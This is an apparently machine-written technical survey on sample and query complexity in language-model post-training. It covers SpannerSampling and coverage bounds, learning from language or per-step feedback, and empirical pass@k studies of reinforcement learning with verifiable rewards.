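Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and whose number of sampling calls is polynomial in C. It only ever draws from the base model. The first phase looks for pairs of answers worth scoring:

1. Take a new prompt and draw many pairs of answers from the base model.
2. For each pair, compute the difference in features ψ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) and its uncertainty √(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ). The matrix Σ records the directions of the pairs scored so far, like the matrix V in LinUCB.
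3. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, score both answers, add the pair to Σ and move on to the next prompt. Otherwise discard the pair without scoring it.

By the determinant argument for linear rewards, the learner scores at most about d/ν² pairs, up to logarithms, however many it draws.

The first phase can miss directions that the base model rarely produces. But a set of answers with probability q under the base model has probability at most C·q under the target. If the number of draws per prompt is much larger than C, the missed directions therefore hardly matter under the target. The additional draws require sampling calls but no scores.

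In the second phase, the learner alternates between fitting θ and collecting new scores. In each round, it fits θ to all the score differences so far by least squares. It draws a comparison answer y′ from the base model, then draws a second answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(predicted advantage of y over y′ / β)

The predicted advantage is ⟨θ, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩ if the first phase covered that direction, and 0 otherwise. The learner scores both answers and adds them to the data.

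Setting uncertain predictions to 0 is called truncation, and it limits the number of draws needed for sampling. The learner produces y by rejection sampling, drawing answers from the base model and accepting each one with a probability proportional to the exponential factor. This takes about as many draws as the largest ratio of the desired distribution to the base model. Without truncation, a single overrated answer in an untested direction could make that ratio very large. In the tested directions, the threshold ν is small enough to keep the prediction error below β. Such an error changes an answer's weight by a factor of at most e, so the ratio stays within a constant factor of C for most prompts and comparison answers.

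Truncation is the opposite of optimism, since it gives uncertain answers no extra weight. SpannerSampling can do without that weight because its first phase has already explored the uncertain directions that are likely to matter.

### The two bounds in numbers

The theorem gives the following bounds, up to constants and logarithms. The last column is for d = 4,096, ε = β = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1,000.

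| Cost | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward queries | (R²/β) · d²/min(ε, β) | 1.7 billion |
| Prompts | (R⁴/β³) · d²/ε | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Sampling calls | C · (R²/β²) · (reward queries)² | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The number of reward queries SpannerSampling needs, like XPO's, does not depend on coverage. When ε is smaller than β, the number grows as 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε², because the errors enter the regularised objective squared. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, SpannerSampling needs a tenth as many queries as XPO's bound requires. Zhao and colleagues have a similar rate, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient when it can reach answers only by sampling.

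The algorithm matches the lower bound in the sense that its number of sampling calls is proportional to C. The remaining factors are huge. At a billion draws a second, 2.8 × 10²³ sampling calls would take about nine million years. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be improved. An actual run might need far fewer draws, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

SpannerSampling still needs many samples after training, because its final policy draws answers from the base model and filters them instead of using new weights that generate good answers directly. The number of draws per answer grows roughly in proportion to C. With the algorithm's constants and C = 1,000, each answer to a user takes between five and eleven million draws. The algorithm also needs C, or an upper limit on it, as an input, because its acceptance rule uses it.

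### Can a better training objective do the same?

SpannerSampling discards most of the answers it draws. Online DPO and XPO instead score answers drawn directly from a linear softmax policy. Foster and colleagues call such methods proper, including any method that explores only by changing the training objective. They prove that no proper method can match SpannerSampling in combining few reward queries with a running time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven.

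3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis is that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve every case with n conditions in time 2^o(n), which grows more slowly than every exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with machine-checked proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power of about n·log log n/√(log n), for n variables. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is deterministic, so it refutes the randomised version too. These running times are in terms of variables rather than conditions, but n conditions contain at most 3n variables, so the refutations still hold.

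The result about proper methods therefore currently has no valid proof, though it may still be true. The proof's central step does not depend on the hypothesis. It encodes Max-k-DNF, a logic puzzle in which each clause requires particular values for up to k variables and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes an answer, and each θ corresponds to an assignment of the variables. Every linear softmax policy puts almost all its probability on a useless default answer unless the assignment for its θ satisfies many clauses. A proper learner must therefore more or less solve the puzzle before it can draw an informative answer. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle because it can keep drawing from the base model until a rare answer appears.

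Restoring the theorem requires a reason to believe that the puzzle is hard enough. A fast proper method would approximate the puzzle's solution in time of roughly d raised to a power of log d, far less than the new 3-SAT algorithms take. An assumption weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis may therefore be enough, if the step from 3-SAT to the puzzle also works under that assumption. Until someone settles this, it is again open whether XPO's objective has an efficient solution.

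The refutation does not affect practical running times. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is the same as exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The coverage lower bound is also unaffected. It is a bound on the number of draws and doesn't rely on any assumption about computational hardness, so it would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

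### When scores are as expensive as draws

The number of reward queries and the amount of sampling differ because of the features. Without features, answers are unrelated actions, and the number of reward queries also grows with coverage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves this for learners that see only one score per complete answer, with a base model that gives every string of H binary digits the same probability. For any coverage C up to 2ᴴ, it sets β = 1/ln C and shows that a learner needs on the order of C reward queries to come within 1/(8 ln C) of the best value on every problem with coverage C. If C is a million, the learner needs roughly a million reward queries to come within about 0.009 of the best value.

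*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for base models trained by gradient descent. In the worst case, any method that receives one score per complete answer may need a number of reward queries exponential in the answer's length to improve much on the base model. Both results are about the number of queries, so they too would hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false.

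### Seeing more of each draw

In Foster and colleagues' framework, a learner that samples an answer sees its features but not its probability. Many real systems also report each token's probability, and the lower bound might be harder to prove for a learner that sees these probabilities. In *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, Rege (2026) examines how much such information can help.

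Rege considers learners that start every draw from the prompt. Suppose two language models differ only in how they continue certain partial answers. A learner can tell them apart only if a draw reaches one of those partial answers. After n draws, the chance of this is at most n times the probability of reaching one in a single draw. This bound is the same whether the learner sees only the text or also the full next-token probability distribution at every step.

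Rege's main example is a hidden path of H tokens. As long as an answer follows the path, the model gives the correct next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, it chooses the rest at random. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the correct one has probability 0.6, and the path has 50 tokens. A complete draw then gets the first 49 tokens right with probability 0.6⁴⁹, or about one in 74 billion. To identify the last token with probability 2/3, the learner needs at least 25 billion such draws.

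If the learner can instead return to a partial answer and draw only the next token, it can recover the path one step at a time. By Rege's bound, 426 draws per step, or 21,300 in total, are enough to identify all 50 tokens with 99 per cent confidence. Poor coverage therefore requires so many more draws because the learner is restricted to complete answers. Foster and colleagues also have a token-by-token method that returns to partial answers, and it can be exponentially more efficient under an additional assumption about the target.

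### Frozen features and true scores

The guarantees for XPO and SpannerSampling in this setting require fixed features, but real training usually changes all the layers of a network, and therefore its features. Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend fairly easily to classes with a small eluder dimension, but they don't know how to treat transformers, the networks behind current language models. Since even a single ReLU neuron can have an exponentially large eluder dimension, that extension would leave out most networks of practical interest.

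Realizability is just as important, because SpannerSampling relies on errors being no larger than β. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, a misspecification of 0.01 allowed errors of 0.64. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.64 changes an answer's weight by a factor of about 600, instead of at most e. The filter could then strongly favour bad answers, and the limit on the number of draws would no longer hold.

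Even if the reward is linear in features of the whole answer, the target may not be expressible as a model that writes one token at a time using linear weights on the same features. A learner then can't draw directly from π_θ. SpannerSampling still works because it needs draws only from the base model, but this difficulty is one reason its result is a filter rather than an ordinary trained model.

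Finally, every reward query must return the true score, apart from random noise. A proof checker meets this condition for formal proofs, but a learned reward model does not. Human preferences can replace numerical scores if they follow a standard model of noisy choice, but the number of queries then grows by a factor exponential in R.

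## Feedback that carries more than one score per answer

Every reward query so far has returned one number for a complete answer. Real feedback often contains more information. For example, a proof checker can report the line where a proof fails, and a teacher can correct a mistake as well as mark it.

Suppose the answer is a password of 20 digits. If the learner finds out only whether the whole password is right, the search can take 10²⁰ tries. If the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong, 10 tries are enough, because each digit has only 10 possible values and the learner can test all 20 digits at once. It can start with twenty 0s, then put a 1 wherever the 0 was wrong, and continue this way up to 9.

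A single number can be nearly as useful if it rises with partial success. If the score is the number of correct digits, the learner can find them all in fewer than 200 tries by changing one digit at a time and watching the score. A pass-or-fail score is much harder to learn from because a try with 19 correct digits gets the same score as a try with none.

### Learning from replies in words

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that receives a reply in words after each action and never sees the reward. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the replies to it. For the password, a hypothesis is one possible password plus the rules for marking tries. The theory assumes that:

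1. The true hypothesis is in the set.
2. The learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis.
3. The learner has a verifier, which compares a hypothesis with the reply to an action and returns a loss between 0 (consistent) and 1.
4. Averaged over the replies that the true hypothesis generates, no other hypothesis has a lower loss.

The verifier rules out a hypothesis only if the feedback contradicts it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, the learner guesses heads, and the reply is "match". The verifier then rules out 0 but keeps 0.1 and 0.5.

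The transfer eluder dimension adapts the eluder dimension to such replies. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η, η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E_{o∼η′}[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ, η′) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here o is a reply to aᵢ generated under η′, ℓ is the verifier's loss, ℓ_min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on such replies, and r_η is the reward function under η. So two hypotheses that fit the same replies must predict nearly the same reward for a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-transfer dependent on those before it.

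Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a chain of L reasoning steps, each with S options, where only a fully correct chain earns a reward. The password example has L = 20 and S = 10.

| Reply to each try | Dimension, up to constants | Most tries needed for the password |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Sᴸ | 10²⁰ |
| Position of the first mistake | S·L | 181 |
| That position and its correction | L | 21 |
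| The whole solution | 1 | 2 |

The counts in the second and third rows assume that one hypothesis in each pair is always the true one, but the definition lets the pair change from action to action. For example, there are 10¹⁹ passwords that end in 0, and any two of them differ somewhere in the first 19 digits. Each can be paired with a hypothesis that changes only its last digit. No earlier try separates the pair, because its first mistake comes before the last digit, so the dimension as defined is at least 10¹⁹. The smaller counts are still the relevant ones, because the regret proof uses only comparisons with the true hypothesis.

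The clearest exponential gap arises in guessing a hidden string of L binary digits when the feedback marks each digit right or wrong. With 20 digits, a learner that sees only rewards faces about a million possible strings, but a learner that sees the marks can work out the whole string after one try. Xu and colleagues give a transfer eluder dimension of 1 for this problem. However, their verifier assigns a loss of only 1/20 to one wrong digit, so the coarser scales in the definition raise the dimension to 20. The dimension is 1 if the verifier instead returns a loss of 1 for any contradiction.

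If the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, the transfer eluder dimension is at most the ordinary eluder dimension, after rescaling the loss. In that case, more informative feedback never makes the problem harder by this measure.

### HELiX

The algorithm HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration) does the following in each round:

1. Drop every hypothesis whose average verifier loss is clearly above the lowest.
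2. If some action is best under all remaining hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take its best action.

The second step handles replies that name the best action without revealing any rewards. With such replies, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one reply. The third step is ordinary optimism.

The regret of HELiX is at most of order

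T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D

up to logarithms, where D is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses, counted up to a fine resolution. Cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for a √T bound. The slower rate arises because the theory assumes only that the verifier's loss is bounded. Noise can then hide a total excess loss of order √T, whereas for squared errors the limit doesn't grow with T. With a suitable squared loss, HELiX also achieves √T.

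The general bound is very loose. For the 20-digit binary string with D = 1, two tries are enough to solve the problem, but the constants in the proof make the bound larger than the number of rounds until about round 12,500.

Errors in interpreting feedback also accumulate over rounds. If the true hypothesis can have an average loss up to Δ above the lowest, the regret bound gains a term of order T√Δ. A Δ of 0.01 can add about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and the dimension. If the learner misjudges rewards by up to δ, the bound gains a term of order δT.

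Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 as the learner. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and was told after each shot whether it had hit a ship and how long that ship was. At each turn, the model proposed three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. If an action was best under all three hypotheses, the algorithm took it. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest score. The algorithm earned more reward in both games than a baseline in which the model reasoned before choosing a single action, and more than a version without the consensus step, which checks for an action that is best under all three hypotheses.

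HELiX used 4.02 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship (2.8 million against 0.7 million) and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better exploration rather than more computation. In ten hand-annotated Battleship games, the proposed hypotheses included the true one in 96 per cent of turns, but the regret proof requires the true hypothesis to remain in the set throughout.

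### A score for every step

Numerical feedback can also contain more than a total score. An outcome reward scores the final answer, while process rewards score each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if badly specified.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can need exponentially more attempts if it sees only the sum of the rewards instead of the reward for each step, even when there are only two steps. In their class of problems, a learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, where d is the number of features, while one that sees only the sum needs a number exponential in d.

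Adding rewards together can lose information. For example, let the action be a point on the unit sphere and let z be its inner product with an unknown direction θ. The first step's reward is (1 + z)/4 + relu(z − ½)/2 and the second's is (1 − z)/4. The total is ½ + relu(z − ½)/2, so a learner that sees only the total has to search for a ReLU neuron's small cap, as in the earlier example. With 100 inputs, that search needs about 10 million trials for an even chance of success. A learner that sees the second reward can calculate θ from 100 noiseless trials.

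Chen and colleagues also show that the gap nearly disappears when, at each step, a single distribution over situations and choices covers everything the candidate policies might do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a similar conclusion for learning from a fixed dataset. If the data cover each situation and choice well enough, outcome scores are as good as step scores, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Covering each situation and choice can be a much weaker requirement than covering each complete sequence, because many sequences may pass through the same situation.

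For a language model, however, the situation is normally the entire answer so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each complete answer. The two kinds of coverage are then the same, so the result does not remove the dependence on the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the process reward, so a learner can get step scores without anyone marking the steps. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected final score above the average for that policy's choices at that point. The learner can estimate it by completing the same partial answer many times. But the number of completions needed can be very large, because if an answer needs 20 right steps and each has probability 1/2, only one completion in 524,288 succeeds on average, even after a right first step.

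### Restarting from partial answers

A learner that can restart from a partial answer can also save draws, as in Rege's example of a hidden path. Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as the largest ratio, over all prompts and partial answers, of the target's probability for the next token to the base model's. If this ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole answer is 2²⁰, or about a million.

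Suppose an answer has 20 steps with two options each, and the base model gives both options probability 1/2. Each right step adds 1/20 to the final score, and the penalty weight β is 0.01. The target then multiplies the odds of each right step by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the step's probability to 99.3 per cent. Token-level coverage is 1.99 and sequence-level coverage is about 917,000.

Without noise, 21 suitably chosen complete answers are enough to determine what each step contributes to the score. The learner must then draw from the target, which takes about 917,000 draws from the base model for each answer kept if it filters complete answers. If it filters one step at a time and continues from each accepted step, it needs about two draws per step, or about 40 per answer.

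The algorithm for the general case, MTSS (MultiTurnSpannerSampling), works from the last step to the first. For each step, it builds a small set of partial answers with informative features and fits weights for the next choice. The number of reward queries is polynomial in the number of features, answer length and 1/ε. The number of sampling calls is polynomial in these and in token-level coverage. Neither depends on vocabulary size, so a step can be a whole lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, since its polynomial factors are much worse than those of SpannerSampling.

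The guarantee requires that the target can be written token by token, with linear weights on features of the partial answer. A linear total reward does not ensure this, because the target's probability for a token depends on the rewards of all the ways the answer could continue after it, and their combined effect need not be linear in those features. This causes no trouble in the example, because the later steps contribute the same amount whichever option comes first.

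Now suppose only an answer with all 20 steps right earns a reward, and the features don't show whether a partial answer is on track. Token-level coverage is still at most 2, but restarting no longer helps, because a right first step looks no different from a wrong one until all the others are right too. A learner that draws whole answers independently needs about a million scored answers on average to find the right one. If someone marks each step as the learner writes it, the learner needs 40 draws of single steps on average.

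### When outcome scores are enough to learn the steps

Outcome scores can still teach a model the right steps if each right step noticeably raises the chance of success. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make this condition precise for a simplified language model. At each of S steps, the model chooses one of several fixed skills, and a checker marks only the final output, as pass or fail. Training makes the choices in passing answers more likely.

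The condition concerns the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step:

ρ = P(pass | the model chooses the skill) / P(pass | it chooses another)

The expected change in the model's preference for that skill is proportional to

P(skill | pass) · (1 − P(skill)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

Training therefore favours the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. Suppose the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, with α > 0, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. If this holds for all policies at least as likely as the initial one to choose the right skill at each step, training finds the right sequence in a number of updates that grows roughly as (1 + 1/α)·S².

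Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each with two skills that are equally likely at first, and every wrong step halves the chance of passing. Then ρ is 2 at each step, however long the chain is. About one answer in 315 passes at the start, and training can improve all the steps at the same time.

The parity functions from earlier are the opposite case. The model must decide for each of 20 random signs whether to include it in the product. Any wrong subset still gives the right output half the time, so a right decision helps only if the other 19 are also right. The ratio is 1 + 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.000002, and detecting an advantage that small takes on the order of 10¹² scored answers.

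This is a failure of the training method, because the scores contain enough information to identify the subset. Each pass or fail reveals the correct output for that prompt, and because parity is linear modulo 2, a few more than 20 random prompts usually determine the subset.

A good ratio doesn't remove the need for coverage either. Barzilai and colleagues train only on passing answers and redraw until they get one, so their count of updates leaves out the failed draws. If only a perfect 20-step answer passes, the ratio is infinite, the best possible value, but each passing answer takes about a million draws at the start.

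The base model can also determine whether the condition holds. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two more digits. The checker always passes "1, 1", and it passes "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. If the base model writes 1 with probability p at each step, a first digit of 1 leads to a pass with probability p and a first digit of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2, so 1 is the better first digit only if p exceeds 1/3. In that case training converges to a policy that always passes, whereas if p is below 1/3 it converges to "2, 2" and passes only half the time.

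Easier problems can provide the missing early successes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that must follow a path through a graph. If enough training examples need only a few steps, the transformer learns from outcome scores a step-by-step method that also works on longer paths. As the share of these easier examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible. The paper's experiments with language models on mathematical problems support this conclusion.

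### Which methods add information

Training on outcome scores still counts as sampling alone, even when the prompts range from easy to hard. Estimating the value of a step by completing the answer from that step many times also counts, since every score comes from a finished answer. MTSS counts too, although it requires the ability to restart from partial answers and an assumption about the form of the target.

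Marks on individual steps, the position of the first mistake, and corrections all add information that a total score doesn't contain. HELiX depends on this kind of feedback. The same proof checker can support learning from a score alone or from richer feedback, depending on whether the learner receives only "pass" or "fail" or also the line that failed. A model's critique of its own answer may help it use what it already knows, but provides no new evidence about the true reward unless it draws on an outside check.

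## Effective dimension and exploration measured in language models

Researchers have measured quantities in real models that are close to two from the theory, the number of features the reward depends on and the probability the base model gives to good answers. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each answer right or wrong and training makes the right ones more likely.

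### Very small updates are often enough

Fine-tuning normally changes every weight in a network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix and adds a product BA to it, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and a rank-one update adjusts 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, which Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, found that rank one was enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. A likely reason is that a mark of right or wrong contains at most one bit. The scores for 300,000 answers therefore contain at most 300,000 bits, and a rank-one update to all the matrices of a large model can store more than that.

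Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used even smaller updates to prove how well a trained model must do on new prompts. They adopted TinyLoRA, an existing method that builds the update from fixed random matrices, so training adjusts only a short list of numbers. Suppose C bits are enough to write down the update, and the model has an average score of R̂ on m training prompts with n answers each. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected score on new prompts from the same source is at least

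R̂ − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The math dataset has 456,285 problems. With 64 answers per problem and δ = 0.05, an update of 6,000 bits has a penalty of 0.076. An update of a million 16-bit numbers would have a penalty of 3.9, which makes the guarantee useless because scores lie between 0 and 1.

They trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy. The guarantee holds only for prompts from the same source as the training data.

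In Zhu and colleagues' method, a teacher with a larger, rank-64 update did the exploring, and a student with the tiny update then learned to imitate it token by token. When they trained the tiny update directly on right-or-wrong scores, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average. Their bound depends on the length of the final description, not on how the learner found it, so, as in the needle problem, an update with a short description can still take a long search to find.

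### Few trainable numbers, many possible surprises

If an update consists of 16 numbers with five possible levels each, there are 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, possible updates, and 38 bits are enough to specify one. Each update could still give a high score to a different answer and treat all the others alike, in which case the eluder dimension would also be about 153 billion. Even a single ReLU neuron can have few parameters and an exponentially large eluder dimension, and a TinyLoRA update acts through many layers of nonlinear units.

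The count would be more informative if the network's output were almost linear in the update. For a very small update v, the output is approximately

f(a; v) ≈ f(a; 0) + ⟨v, ∇f(a)⟩

where ∇f(a) lists how fast the output changes with each trainable number. The class is then linear in 16 features, and its eluder dimension is of order 16 log(1/ε). The part that the approximation leaves out counts as misspecification, which a linear learner can amplify by a factor of about √16 = 4. The low-rank experiments do not measure how large this part is.

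The low-rank results also measure changes to the policy, whereas the eluder dimension describes the reward functions that the learner considers possible. A low dimension does not guarantee good coverage. In the earlier example with a single feature, online DPO still had to score about a million answers. The low-rank results therefore show how little a model has to change once it has useful scores, but they do not show how many draws it needs to get those scores.

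### What repeated drawing reaches

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each draw, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c right ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

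Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.997 |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

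Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using mathematics, programming and visual reasoning benchmarks. The mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

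A base model might reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On two competition problems, they found that the base model was likely to produce the trained model's answers. They concluded that training made the models faster at finding solutions the models could already reach.

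By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model as k increased. Written solutions contain far more information than scores and can include steps that the base model would almost never try.

### Grading the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if another language model judges the written reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

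They also show how scores for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a smaller probability β, and a share p of the model's answers uses sound reasoning. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, compares each answer's score with the average of a group of answers to the same problem. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average training weights are

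(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these are about 1.4 and −0.16, so training favours sound reasoning. But training can reinforce sound reasoning only if the model produces some.

Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand, but their results suggest that guessing cannot explain all of the base models' success. CoT-Pass@K covers many more answers but depends on how well the judge assesses the reasoning. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, a large K gives a model many chances to pass with it, just as it gives a model many chances to guess the right answer.

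### Which crossovers are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, September 2026) tested whether chance could explain the reported crossovers. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k use the same answers, so a few lucky draws may put the base model ahead over a long range of k. Yang therefore used a confidence band covering all values of k at once, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

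Nine public models were tested with the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had analysed. Only one met the standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. For DeepScaleR, one of the nine, the result depended on the length limit. At 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its answers, against 12.2 per cent for the trained version, and there was no crossover. At 32,000 tokens, there was a clear crossover on the same problems.

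Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 answers from each model per problem:

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead over base at k = 128 | Where the base model overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No crossover |
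| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No clear crossover |

Some losses at large k are therefore real, but they are small and do not occur in every model. Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that early training runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL was trained for longer on more varied tasks and had the largest gain at k = 1, but it still fell behind at k = 128.

### Problems that training makes unreachable

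With 128 answers per problem, the difference in pass@128 is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of lost ones, divided by the total. DeepScaleR lost 33 of the 1,060 problems and gained 12, while ProRL lost 33 and gained 11. The base model might still be able to solve the gained problems, because a model that solves a problem in 0.5 per cent of draws fails all 128 draws more than half the time.

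Problems that look equally hard for the base model can have very different outcomes after training. The base model solved two problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL, a trained model, solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the lost problems, each trained model gave its most common wrong answer in more than half of its attempts. Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution for nine problems that an earlier test had shown to be lost. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, but with 4,096 tokens it succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on the eight problems whose solutions were long enough.

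When scores are 0 or 1, the KL-regularised target multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) on every problem, so reaching it exactly would raise pass@k at every k. These losses must therefore come from how training approximates the target and generalises to new problems. Yang's test excluded DeepScaleR's training problems, so the model had never been trained on scores for its answers to the test problems. A model can be confidently wrong on such a problem because no observation has tested its answer, which is also why the doctor in the first section never corrected the estimate for treatment 3.

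In a controlled comparison, Yang trained several copies of one base model and drew up to k = 4,096 answers per problem on 3,000 new problems. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though the confidence bands there include zero difference. A copy fine-tuned on reference solutions led the base model by 24 problems, a statistically clear difference. Yue and colleagues also found that the model trained on written solutions kept its advantage at large k.

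### How small groups miss rare answers

GRPO learns from a group of answers only if some are right and some are wrong. If all the scores are the same, each score equals the group's average and the model doesn't change. When the right answer has a probability of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight contains it.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse problems that have both common and rare right answers. Let μ be the total probability of a right answer, and let τ be the part that belongs to a rare kind of solution. A group of N answers changes the model but misses the rare kind with probability

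(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance of missing the rare kind. The other two remove the cases in which all answers are right or all are wrong. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the result is 48 per cent for N = 2, 84 per cent for N = 8, 52 per cent for N = 32 and 8 per cent for N = 128. Very small groups often leave the model unchanged and very large groups usually include the rare solution, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to reinforce common solutions while missing the rare one. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare solution can then become less likely even though it is right.

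A test on a model with seven billion parameters showed a similar pattern. These are average scores on six mathematical benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| Groups of 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| Groups of 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| Groups of 8, with F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

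F-GRPO multiplies each group's update by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of right answers in the group. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven right answers out of eight has a weight of 0.35, and a group with one has a weight of 0.94. With this weighting, groups of eight reach about the same pass@256 as groups of 32, using a quarter as many sampled answers.

*F-GRPO* also reports a maze experiment in which pass@k can fall even though each problem has only one right path. Losing alternative solutions to the same problem therefore cannot fully explain why pass@k falls. Training can also improve performance on some problems while worsening it on others.

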